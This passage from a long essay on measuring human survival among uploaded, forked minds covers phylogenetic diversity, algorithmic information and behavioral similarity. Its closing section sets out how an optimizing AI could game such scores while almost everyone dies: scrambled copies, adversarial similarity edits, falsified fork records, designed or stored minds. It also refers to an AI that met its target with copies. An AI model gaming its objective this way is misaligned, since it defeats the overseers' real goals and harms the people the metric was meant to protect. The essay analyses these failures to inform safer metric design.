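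Suppose a 40-year-old forks. One instance lives for one year while the other runs faster and lives for three, and then they merge. Just before the merge, the two have a PD of 44 years.

| Measure | What it counts | Score after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| AllPaths-PD | every branch that leads to a survivor | 44 |
| MaxWeightTree-PD | the longest tree inside the network | 43 |
| AverageTree-PD | the average tree, if both forks are equally likely | 42 |
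| MinWeightTree-PD | the shortest tree inside the network | 41 |
| Network-PD | each branch in proportion to what survivors inherit from it | 32, if half of each fork's features pass on independently |

AllPaths-PD is the only one of these measures that doesn't fall when forks merge. It suits a merge that preserves everything both forks lived through. In the earlier example of a million people who each run a fork overnight, the headcount halves in the morning, but AllPaths-PD stays the same.

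However, AllPaths-PD counts a branch in full even if almost nothing from it survives. If a killer copied one memory from each of 999,999 victims into the last person alive, every victim would be an ancestor of the survivor in the network, so the score would stay at 40 million years.

Network-PD is meant for partial inheritance. *Phylogenetic Network Diversity Parameterized by Reticulation Number and Beyond* (2024) describes it as the expected number of distinct features among the survivors. If the survivor took on a millionth of each victim's features, the victims would together add only about 40 years.

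The merged mind's low score in the table comes from the 40 years before the fork. Each fork's copy of a memory from that time has an independent 50% chance of surviving the merge, so the memory survives with a probability of 75%, and the 40 years count as 30. As a result, the merged mind has a lower score than the person had before forking. A well-designed merge would surely keep whatever both forks remember, which would raise the score to 42. Anyone using the measure would still have to work out how much of each fork the merged mind had kept.

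Networks also make the calculations harder. On a tree, an optimizer that can save only a fixed number of minds finds the best group by repeatedly adding whichever mind adds the most diversity. *On the Complexity of Optimising Variants of Phylogenetic Diversity on Phylogenetic Networks* (2021) shows that finding the best group is NP-hard for most of the network versions. For MinWeightTree-PD and AverageTree-PD, even scoring a given group is NP-hard. According to Wicke and Mooers, mathematicians and computer scientists have driven much of this work, and biologists have not yet established which version is most meaningful in practice.

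### How much of a tree survives mass death

The biologists Sean Nee and Robert May reported in 1997 that about 80% of the tree of life could survive the loss of about 95% of species. If the same were true of minds, a massacre would barely lower PD. Their result assumes that species die at random, which biologists call a "field of bullets", and that the tree has the shape that population geneticists call a coalescent.

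A coalescent traces lineages backwards in time and joins random pairs. Joins happen quickly while there are many lineages and slowly when few are left. Most species therefore sit on very short twigs, and a few long branches near the root make up much of the tree. If *k* of *n* species survive, the expected length that remains, as a share of the original, is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)).

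With a million species and 50,000 survivors, this comes to 79%, close to Nee and May's figure. With 1,000 species and 50 survivors, it is only 60%.

Mooers, Gascuel and colleagues (2010), in *Branch Lengths on Birth-Death Trees and the Expected Loss of Phylogenetic Diversity*, argue that real evolutionary trees look quite different. They prefer the Yule model, in which every lineage splits at the same constant rate and none dies out. The twigs that lead to living species then make up half of the tree's total length. If a fraction *s* of species survives, a large Yule tree keeps

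−*s* ln *s*/(1 − *s*),

which is 16% when 95% of species die.

Their evidence for the Yule model comes from published trees. In a collection of 245, the twigs tended to be slightly longer than the model predicts, whereas a coalescent implies shorter ones. In an overlapping set of 289, more than 80% either fitted the Yule model or had splits closer to the root than it predicts. Mooers and colleagues acknowledge that biologists may not have sampled the species in these trees at random.

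*Predicting the loss of phylogenetic diversity under non-stationary diversification models* (Lambert and Steel, 2013) extends the analysis to many other tree shapes. When species die at random, the expected share of a large tree that remains is at least as large as the share of species that survive. The two are equal in a star tree, where every lineage separates at the root. The table shows what remains of a tree with a million tips.

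| Tree shape | 5% survive | 0.1% survive, as in the sample case |
|---|---|---|
| Coalescent | 79% | 52% |
| Lineages die out half as often as they split | 18% | 0.9% |
| Yule | 16% | 0.7% |
| Star | 5% | 0.1% |

On every tree except the star, losses start slowly and then accelerate. On a Yule tree, each further 1% of species lost removes less than 1% of the tree until about 68% of species have gone, and more than 1% after that. Extrapolating from the first deaths would therefore underestimate the damage.

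Real extinctions are not random, because related species often face the same threats. Purvis, Agapow and colleagues (2000), in *Nonrandom Extinction and the Loss of Evolutionary History*, found that this put an additional 120 genera of birds and mammals at risk. But *Phylogenetically Clustered Extinction Risks Do Not Substantially Prune the Tree of Life* found that clustering alone added little to the expected loss of PD on simulated Yule trees.

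### The shape of a population with uploads

The tree for today's population is a star, because nobody has forked and every branch begins at birth. PD therefore falls by 99.9% in the sample case, just as a headcount does. It also falls by 80% in the majority case if the million people have lived separate lives. If each type consisted of one person and their exact copies, the 800,000 deaths would not reduce PD.

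The shape of the family tree depends on when people fork as well as how often. If they fork soon after uploading and the forks then live apart for centuries, most of the tree is long, separate branches, and mass death still counts as a large loss. If most forks are recent, their branches are short, and many minds can die before the score falls much.

The family tree of forks could be a coalescent if hardware were scarce. Suppose there is room for a million minds, and whenever one forks, the operator deletes another at random. This is close to an asexual version of Wright's ideal population, and after enough replacements the tree becomes a coalescent. Killing all but 1,000 minds would then leave about half of the tree.

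That answer may be right, because most of the victims would have close forks among the survivors. The greater disaster would have come earlier, as the last living instances of one original person after another died. PD falls by at least 40 years each time that happens.

Clustered deaths could matter more for forks than for species, since one person's forks might well run on the same servers. Suppose 1,000 people each exist as ten forks that separated a year ago, after 40 years of shared life. Each family has those 40 years plus one year for each fork, or 50 years of distinct life. If half of the 10,000 minds die at random, nearly every family keeps at least one member and PD falls by about 10%. If the same number die but they make up 500 whole families, PD falls by 50%. A headcount falls by 50% in both cases.

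### Years that add nothing

The serious weakness of PD for minds is that branches grow at the same rate whatever the forks experience. Two forks that spend a year in identical empty rooms add as much to the score as two that spend it raising different children. The next table shows how this affects the four cases if nobody else dies, forks or is born during the following 40 years. Both columns give the change from the score before the event.

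| Case | Immediately | After 40 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | none | +200% |
| Sample | −99.9% | −99.8% |
| Majority, with separate lives | −80% | −60% |
| Scrambled copies | −99.9999% | almost none |

At first the scrambled copies score only 40 years in total, because adding noise takes no time and so creates no branch. Forty years later, the score has recovered from the murder of 999,999 people. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, this would take about two weeks. An optimizer that maximizes only the later score would choose this case over the majority case, as would one that maximizes headcount.

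Even without copying, the years that survivors live can offset deaths in the score. A million people add a million years to the tree every year, which is as much as 25,000 forty-year-olds contribute. A killer could murder nearly 25,000 forty-year-olds a year without lowering the score.

Measuring branches in calendar time instead of experienced time would remove the reward for speed, but a fork would then gain as much weight from being switched off for a year as from living through it.

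Biologists also disagree about what branch lengths should represent. Wicke and Mooers list elapsed time, genetic change and the number of new features, and stress that these aren't simple rescalings of one another. Faith originally counted changes in features. If we counted changes in minds, an idle year would add nothing to the score, but random alterations would raise it, so an optimizer could inflate the score with meaningless differences.

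Even an accurate count of years or changes can be a poor measure of what minds contain. Under a simple model in which each feature appears once and never disappears, phylogenetic diversity (PD) matches the number of distinct features. Human minds break both conditions, because people learn the same things separately and forget things they have learned. If a million people each learn the same multiplication table, PD counts the time each of them spent on it as distinct life.

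People also forget, much as species can lose features. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* models this loss in species and finds that a mass extinction probably destroys a larger share of features than of phylogenetic diversity. Similarly, when two forks have forgotten most of their shared past, more of what each one has is unique to it, so the death of either would be a greater loss than their family tree suggests.

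## Can the information in human minds be measured and compared?

Phylogenetic diversity uses time as a proxy for what minds contain. If minds run as software, each mind is also a file, and algorithmic information theory provides a general account of how much information a file contains. It assigns an amount of information to a single object, whereas Shannon entropy describes a source that produces messages with certain probabilities. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes the field as combining Turing's theory of computation with Shannon's theory of information.

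### The shortest description of everyone

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

*K*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}.

Here *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer and |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

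The choice of programming language makes little difference to the complexity of long files. As Shen (2015) explains in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, a program can always begin with a translator for another language. Changing the language therefore changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, however long the file is.

One could measure how much of humanity survives by the length of the shortest program that outputs all the survivors' minds. The shortest program for two copies of a string is at most a small constant longer than the shortest program for one. For a million copies of a mind, the program needs to contain only one mind and the number of copies, and that number takes about 20 bits.

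Applying this to the four cases requires a figure for how much information a mind holds. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult remembers roughly a billion bits from experience. The table assumes that each distinct person holds a billion bits and shares none of them with anyone else.

| Case | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹⁵ bits, plus about 40 | almost none |
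| Sample | 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹² bits | −99.9% |
| Majority, with separate lives | 10¹⁵ bits | 2 × 10¹⁴ bits | −80% |
| Majority, with identical members | 2 × 10⁹ bits | 2 × 10⁹ bits | almost none |
| Scrambled copies, 1,000 random bits each | 10¹⁵ bits | 2 × 10⁹ bits | −99.9998% |
| Scrambled copies, a billion random bits each | 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹⁵ bits | almost none |

Joint description length also works well when people have a lot in common, a case in which Leinster and Cobbold's index works badly. Suppose 99% of every mind is the same in everyone, so that each person has 10 million bits of their own. The program describes the common part once and adds 10 million bits for each person. In the sample case, the total still falls by 99.89%.

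Killing someone can raise the score, but only trivially in a realistic population. A program that outputs everyone can be modified to output everyone except one victim by specifying whom to leave out, which takes about 33 bits for eight billion people. A death therefore adds at most about 33 bits, while it normally removes everything that only the victim knew.

The exception is a group of minds that follows a pattern. If one mind has 20 optional details, each present or absent, running every combination gives 1,048,576 slightly different minds, but a very short program can describe them all. If each mind is then deleted or kept by coin toss, the program also has to list which ones are left, which takes about a million bits. Deleting about half the minds has therefore raised the score. The increase is only a thousandth of Landauer's figure for one person, but strictly speaking it breaks the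 rule that no killing should raise the score.

### Why noise scores highest

The last row of the table is a much bigger problem. Shen shows that more than 99% of all strings of a given length have a complexity within a few bits of that length, so filling a memory with random bits raises its score almost as much as possible. With 1,000 random bits per copy, a million scrambled copies gain a billion bits altogether, which is about Landauer's estimate of what one person remembers, so the crowd scores as two people. With a billion random bits per copy, it scores as a million people.

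An early proposal on an internet forum met the same objection. It suggested choosing between any two situations by picking the one with more information or complexity. Its author hoped this rule would explain why knowledge, diversity and the natural environment are valuable and why destruction and censorship are usually wrong. Another participant pointed out that a cloud of gas in thermal equilibrium has maximum informational complexity. The author had already conceded that the hard part was deciding how to measure complexity, and in what.

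### The distance between two minds

The same theory gives a distance between any two files. Write *K*(*x*|*y*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y* as an input. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the distance as

*E*(*x*, *y*) = max{*K*(*x*|*y*), *K*(*y*|*x*)}.

They prove that a single program of about this length can convert either file into the other. In the simplest example, *x* and *y* are unrelated random strings of equal length, and a list of the positions where they differ is enough to turn either string into the other.

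Bennett and colleagues also prove that this distance is universal, meaning that if two files are close in any respect that a program could detect, within a very broad class of distances, their information distance is also small. For example, if someone copied a file that stores a mind and flipped every bit in the copy, the distance between the two files would be nearly zero, because "flip every bit" is a very short program.

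The absolute number of bits by which two files differ can be misleading, however. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi note in *Clustering by Compression* that two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases are very different if they differ by 9,000 bases, while two full genomes of 3 billion bases that differ by the same amount are almost identical. The usual remedy is to divide the distance by the complexity of the more complex file. Two scrambled copies that differ by 1,000 bits out of a billion are then one millionth apart.

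The differences still add up. If Weitzman's function counts the first copy as 1 and each of the other 999,999 as a millionth, the million copies together score about 2, the same as with joint description length.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Cilibrasi and Vitanyi replace it with the size *C* of a file after ordinary compression. The result is the normalized compression distance:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}] / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

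Here *xy* is one file followed by the other. If two files compress to 100 and 120 megabytes separately and to 180 megabytes together, their distance is (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67.

The method works well without any knowledge of the subject. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to reconstruct the accepted family tree of 24 species from their mitochondrial DNA, and to sort 36 pieces of music into jazz, pop and classical with six errors. But when they compared English translations of Russian authors, the method grouped the works partly by translator. It could similarly group uploads by the type of scanner that recorded them.

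Compressors also miss many similarities. The distances in these experiments were often between 0.85 and 1.2, so even related files looked almost unrelated. The common program gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repetitions. If a mind took up 125 megabytes, gzip would store a second copy almost in full, so the copy would count as another person. A better compressor would detect the repetition, but Cilibrasi and Vitanyi stress that nobody can calculate how far any compressor's distances are from the ideal ones.

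*Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* (Cohen and Vitányi, 2012) extends the distance from pairs to collections that may contain identical members. The most natural formula gave two unrelated strings a score of 1, but adding a second copy of one of them lowered the score to about ½. The ecological indices fall similarly in the copying case. Cohen and Vitányi prevent the drop in their measure by scoring every collection at least as high as any smaller collection within it, so adding a member never lowers the score.

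*Test Set Diameter* (2015) applies this distance to sets of software tests, where variety is desirable. It is no use for counting survivors because the score can't rise meaningfully above 1, so two strangers can score as high as eight billion people. Without the division, the distance for a collection is roughly its joint description length minus that of its simplest member, which is the original measure with one person left out.

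### What nobody can prove

Every compressor gives an upper limit on a file's complexity. If it shrinks the file to 90 megabytes, the true complexity is at most 90 megabytes plus the length of the decompression program, but it could be far lower. Shen describes a procedure that tries all short programs and allows them more and more running time. Its estimates fall towards the true complexity and eventually reach it, but no general method can tell when that has happened.

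This is a practical concern because noise is easy to generate. A pseudorandom generator turns a short starting number into millions of bits that look random. Scrambling the copies with these bits would barely raise their true complexity, but an estimate from an ordinary compressor would include every bit.

A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin shows that better compressors would not remove the limitation. For any consistent set of axioms that can express claims about the complexity of strings, there is a number *c* such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that any particular string has a complexity above *c*.

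Suppose that the axioms prove only true statements and can be used to prove that a particular string has a complexity above a million bits. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this of any string, and print that string. The program has to contain only the axioms and the number one million, so it is much shorter than a million bits. But the program prints the string, so the string's complexity is below a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

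Shen estimates that for most natural choices the limit is no higher than about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. So nobody could prove that the minds of all eight billion people together contain more information than a short text file. By the same argument, an auditor can't prove that two minds are more than about 100,000 bits apart, although they can prove that two minds are similar by producing a short program that turns one into the other.

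The exact limit has no deep significance. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's objection that the limit depends heavily on the computer used in the definition. One can choose a computer that makes the limit zero or as large as one likes, but every computer has some limit.

There can also be good evidence for a claim that nobody can prove. Shen imagines someone who tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. With overwhelming probability, the complexity of the list is far above 100,000, although nobody can prove it. We can be confident of this because we know how the list was made. Similarly, the best evidence that two people differ is that they have lived different lives, and an inspector who had only their files would have to take that history on trust.

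### Separating structure from noise

Several measures try to count only the meaningful part of a file. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, use cream in coffee to explain what such a measure should do. The cream starts on top, which is easy to describe. Fully mixed coffee is also easy to describe, though its entropy is higher. A good measure of complexity should be highest in between, when the cream forms swirls and tendrils.

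Aaronson and colleagues' measure, apparent complexity, blurs the image of the cup before compressing it, so that random specks average out. It is easy to compute, but someone has to decide what to blur. They think physics suggests sensible choices, because people observe large features of a liquid more easily than small ones. There is no similar guide for deciding which of a person's memories are incidental.

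Sophistication avoids that choice by splitting the description of a string into a model that captures its regularities and the data that pick out the string from all those that fit the model. The sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest model for which both parts together are at most *c* bits longer than the string's shortest possible description. Random noise has a sophistication close to zero because its model is just "any string of this length".

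This is an elegant solution to the problem of noise, but it comes at a high cost:

- Sophistication is even harder to estimate than Kolmogorov complexity, because one has to search for the best model and the best data at the same time.
- It can be very unstable. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, prove that for some strings a small change in *c* shifts the result by three quarters of the string's length. For a string of a billion bits, that would be 750 million bits. They don't show that anything like a human mind behaves this way.
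- The output of a short program that uses random numbers almost always has low sophistication, however intricate it looks. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the measure never becomes large for physical systems such as the coffee cup. If the laws of physics and the early universe are simple, this could be true of people as well.

Logical depth, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, measures time instead of length. It is the least time in which a program at most *c* bits longer than the shortest one can produce the string. Noise has little depth because the program only has to copy it out. One participant in the forum discussion suggested a similar idea, judging the loss of something by how much computation it would take to recreate it, but admitted that some programs compute very boring things for a very long time. Aaronson and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that short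 and fast programs can produce extremely complicated patterns.

Depth would also change little after mass death. Much of the computation behind any person presumably went into evolution and culture, which the survivors share with the dead. A program that had already recreated this shared history for 1,000 people might need relatively little extra time to produce the other 999,000.

The third candidate is effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed as the information content of an object's regularities. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely and proves that incompressible strings count as simple. The paper also shows that any string with an effective complexity above a certain threshold must have an astronomically large logical depth, which is the time needed to compute the string from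 a nearly shortest description. A mind that took shape in a few decades, in a universe with simple laws, is unlikely to have such depth, so its effective complexity is probably below the threshold.

The three measures are similar, so the choice among them matters less than it seems. Antunes and colleagues prove that sophistication and logical depth nearly agree once one converts running time into program length and adjusts *c* slightly. Effective complexity is close to both.

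*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Configuration files full of randomly generated keys contain almost none, because there is nothing in them to learn. The limit on computing power makes epiplexity a more realistic measure than sophistication, but it also makes the result depend on the observer. According to the paper, epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular purpose.

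A further problem with all of these measures is that they would ignore much of what makes people individuals. The model for a crowd would describe how human minds work and what sorts of lives people lead, and the data would pick out the actual individuals. Details such as the name of someone's first teacher or the street they grew up on are about as unpredictable as coin tosses, so they would mostly belong to the data, which the measures discard. A thousand survivors could support almost the same model as a million people, so the sample case would barely lower the score.

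### Telling people apart by their brains

Measurements of the differences between people are much cruder than these theories require. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting* (2015), Finn, Shen and colleagues used brain scans of 126 people from the Human Connectome Project. They divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how strongly the activity of each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave each person a profile of 35,778 numbers. They then matched each person's profile from one day to the most similar profile from another day. This identified the right person 93% to 94% of the time when both scans were taken at rest, and 54% to 87% of the time when at least one was taken during a task.

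Later work found that these profiles are fairly stable. Horien, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *The individual functional connectome is unique and stable over months to years*, could still recognize people after one or two years. Waller, Brovkin and colleagues (2017) were more cautious in *Evaluating the replicability, specificity, and generalizability of connectome fingerprints*. They replicated the high accuracy in 900 people from the same project, but accuracy was lower in 84 people with scans of more ordinary quality. They also expected accuracy to drop considerably in larger groups, and concluded that different people's profiles may be quite similar.

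How reliably people can be identified is a poor guide to how much they differ. Singling out one person among 126 takes only 7 bits, and one among eight billion takes 33. Fingerprints identify people reliably, but the distance between two fingerprints doesn't measure how different their owners' minds are.

Uploads would allow much more detailed comparisons, but the extra detail might not help. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) mentions estimates of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses in a brain. If each synapse holds a few bits, a complete scan contains at least 10,000 times as much information as Landauer thought people remember. Landauer suspected that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its memories need. A comparison of raw scans would therefore consist mostly of differences that may never affect what anyone thinks or does, and many of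 them could be noise.

### Comparing people by what they do

One can also compare people's behavior instead of their brains. In the simplest version, two people answer the same questions, and the distance between them is the share they answer differently. This measure ignores random changes to a memory that never affect an answer, so a scrambled copy with only such changes counts as identical to the original. The distances could also supply the similarities that ecology's diversity indices need.

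*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can reproduce individuals. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave the transcripts to a language model that played each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behavior, the simulations matched about 69% of people's answers. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

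On any behavioral measure of distance, the 81% figure puts people 0.19 away from themselves two weeks earlier, so some of the difference between two forks would also be ordinary inconsistency. Simulations given only basic demographic facts reached 71%, so most of the agreement behind the 85% figure came from what people in similar circumstances have in common.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025) reports 19 studies that compared people's answers with those of language models given detailed information about them. The models matched individual answers with 75% accuracy, but models given only demographics were just as accurate. Detailed personal information improved the correlation between the models' answers and people's actual answers, but only to about 0.2. An upload that performed this way would score high on behavioral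 similarity to the original person but lack most of what set that person apart.

Behavioral distance also depends on which questions are asked. Nearly everyone would give the same answers about multiplication tables and completely different answers about their childhood memories. A questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of question would put two strangers at a distance of about 0.5, and changing the mixture could move that distance anywhere between about 0 and 1.

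Asking every possible question doesn't solve this. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) discusses information distance alongside the physicist Satosi Watanabe's Ugly Duckling theorem, named for the claim that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if all properties count equally. If yes-or-no questions can divide people into two groups in any way at all, then exactly half of these questions put any two people who differ in some respect in the same group. Every pair of strangers is then equally similar, and so is every pair of scrambled copies, unless someone decides that some questions matter more than others.

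### How fast a fork diverges

Landauer's work allows a rough estimate of how quickly two forks would diverge. According to Merkle, Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, sensitive tests measured how much they had retained, often by comparing them with people who had never encountered the material. People retained close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits.

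Merkle considers the lifetime figure accurate only to within a factor of about ten. The figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and Landauer cautioned against reading too much into it in the title of his follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

A more recent estimate concerns how fast people process information, whether or not they remember it. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the maximum at around 10 bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. They got similar figures for very different activities. For example, they calculated that a competitor took in about 11.8 bits per second while inspecting a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, according to the New York Times (2024).

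A fork that remembered everything at that rate would diverge five times as fast as Landauer's figure implies. The table gives the new information in each fork, with the share of a billion-bit mind in brackets. These figures rest on the assumptions that forks are awake 16 hours a day and that their experiences have nothing in common.

| Time apart | At 2 bits per second | At 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
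| One day | 115,200 bits (0.01%) | 576,000 bits (0.06%) |
| One year | 42 million bits (4%) | 210 million bits (21%) |
| Time until a fork has a billion new bits | 24 years | 5 years |

The first column is probably closer to the truth, though it is likely to be too high over long periods because people forget. It gives much the same answer as the family tree, on which a fork of a 40-year-old added about 2% of a person after a year. The two agree because a constant rate of learning makes information proportional to time. But two forks who spent the year in identical empty rooms would add almost nothing when measured by information, while the family tree would still count the year. If they watched the same films and read the same books, the program that describes them both would need to contain those memories only once.

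If people remember two bits per second, the 1,000 random bits in a scrambled copy equal a little over eight minutes of remembered experience. Chaitin's limit of about 100,000 bits equals about 14 hours, so after one waking day apart, two forks would differ by more than anyone could prove.

However, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a difference matters. A fork might gain many bits by spending a month learning old football scores and remain much the same person. If one fork learns that her daughter has died and the other learns that her daughter is safe, the news differs by a single bit, but the two may lead entirely different lives from then on.

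## How could an optimizer raise the score without saving anyone?

Diversity-weighted measures can be wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit them. An optimizer would look for their weaknesses and exploit them together. If it could also write and edit minds, it could build whatever population scores highest. It could keep the score high in at least five ways while nearly everyone dies.

### Meaningless differences

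The most direct way is to create the scrambled-copies case on purpose. This raises the score if the measure is description length or anything else that gives full credit for a detectable difference, such as a count of alleles, or the order 0 Hill number if every distinguishable mind is a type.

Small differences add only a little to the score under Weitzman's function, so the optimizer needs more copies. If two strangers are 0.99 apart and two scrambled copies are 0.01 apart, about 800 billion copies of one person score as much as eight billion people. Leinster and Cobbold's index is resistant to this method as long as the similarity values used in it ignore the differences between copies.

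### Errors in the similarity measure

The optimizer can look for ways to defeat that index with changes that hardly matter to a mind but greatly affect the similarity numbers. Suppose the distance between two people is the share of 1,000 yes-or-no questions they answer differently. The optimizer could give every copy its own random table of answers and leave the rest of the mind alone. Any two copies would then disagree on about half of the questions. Real strangers agree on many everyday facts, so they could easily disagree on fewer than half, in which case the copies would score as more varied than a crowd of different people.

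Embeddings have a similar weakness. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a neural network can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. If a network turned minds into lists of numbers, an optimizer could search for equally slight edits that give copies of the same mind very different lists. This threatens every measure that calculates similarity from the content of minds, including Leinster and Cobbold's index, the Vendi Score and Weitzman's function. Phylogenetic diversity measured in years depends instead on records of who forked from whom, which an optimizer might falsify.

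### A small representative sample

The optimizer could also keep a few real people and choose them well. This can work when the score is submodular, as phylogenetic diversity is, so that each additional person tends to contribute less than the last. In symbols, for a score *f*, a new member *x*, and a group *A* within a larger group *B*:

*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*).

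One diversity-weighted measure is the number of languages with at least one living speaker. If one speaker of Icelandic survives, saving more of them adds nothing to the score. There are about 7,000 living languages, so 7,000 well-chosen survivors would be enough to keep the score at its maximum while more than 99.999% of humanity died.

Finding the best group of *k* people can be extremely hard, but an optimizer can come close by repeatedly adding whichever person raises the score most. If the score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when someone joins, this greedy method scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best group of *k* would score. Adding everyone in the best group would close the whole gap between the current score and the best one, so by submodularity at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well.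 After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. With 3*k* people, the gap falls below 5% of the original.

How easy a submodular measure is to game depends on how quickly the gain from each added person shrinks. A headcount is also submodular, but its gains never shrink, because every new person adds exactly one. On Leinster and Cobbold's index, with a similarity of 0.01 between strangers, 9,801 people are enough to come within one point of the ceiling of 100.

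An optimizer can also preserve many more rare alleles than chance would. A random 1,000 survivors would probably include no carriers of a given allele whose frequency is 1 in 10,000. But a million people carry about 200 copies of that allele, and the optimizer needs to keep only one carrier.

### Designed minds

An optimizer that can create artificial minds could raise the score without any people, by making those minds as different from one another as possible. If two human strangers have a similarity of 0.01, then 101 artificial minds with nothing in common score 101 on Leinster and Cobbold's index, which is more than all of humanity scores.

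Other measures are harder to match in this way. The order 1 Vendi Score of eight billion people would be about 6.7 billion, so the optimizer would need that many wholly distinct minds. With Weitzman's function, it would need about 7.9 billion. But each mind could be as small and use as few resources as the measure allowed.

More accurate similarity numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the designed minds really are different from one another. They might also be much worse than a random selection of strangers. Traits that people share, such as affection for their children or a sense of humor, lower the score, so optimizing for the score favors leaving them out.

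### Minds in storage

The population that needs the fewest resources consists of minds stored as files and never run. A stored mind contains the same information as a running one and differs from other minds to the same degree, so its description length and similarity scores are the same unless a separate rule excludes stored minds. If Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for one person's memories is about right, the memories of eight billion people would fit on a million one-terabyte drives. Complete brain scans would take far more space, but they would need no food, housing or computation.

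A stored person could be woken later, so storage isn't necessarily death, but the score gives the optimizer no reason ever to wake anyone. Counting only running minds would help little, because the optimizer could run each mind for one second a year, using about one 32-millionth of the computation needed to run it continuously.

| Route | Measures it defeats | Measures that resist it |
|---|---|---|
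| Meaningless differences | Allele counts, order 0 with very fine types, description length, and Weitzman's function if there are enough copies | Leinster and Cobbold's index, if its similarities discount the noise |
| Similarity errors | Leinster and Cobbold's index, Vendi Score, Weitzman's function | Phylogenetic diversity in years, if the records are honest |
| Small sample | Heterozygosity, Leinster and Cobbold's index if strangers are slightly alike, phylogenetic diversity on a coalescent | Headcount, description length, Weitzman's function |
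| Designed minds | All of the measures, including headcount | Phylogenetic diversity for a while, because new minds start with short branches |
| Stored minds | Description length and all similarity-based measures | A headcount of running minds, until the optimizer runs each one briefly |

### Why strong optimization breaks a proxy

The usual name for this kind of failure is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, all of which could affect a measure of survivors:

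- Regressional: a high score is partly luck. If a noisy test picks the thousand most distinctive people, it favors those whose distinctiveness it happened to overestimate.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. A more varied human population may usually be a larger one, but a few designed minds could be more varied than all of humanity.
- Causal: raising the score directly doesn't produce what normally causes it. Variety results from many people living their own lives, and manufacturing variety doesn't bring those people back.
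- Adversarial: an agent with other aims exploits the measure, like the AI that met its floor with copies.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early formal result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources, but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on one that its goal includes.

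This isn't always a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and no feasible gain elsewhere could make up for an unlimited loss of it.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each gets 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 to each of them. If no amount can go below zero, the other two get nothing and the total is 14.1. Diversity is one of the attributes this system omits. A survival score would include it, but could omit whether anyone is awake, happy or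 the same person as before.

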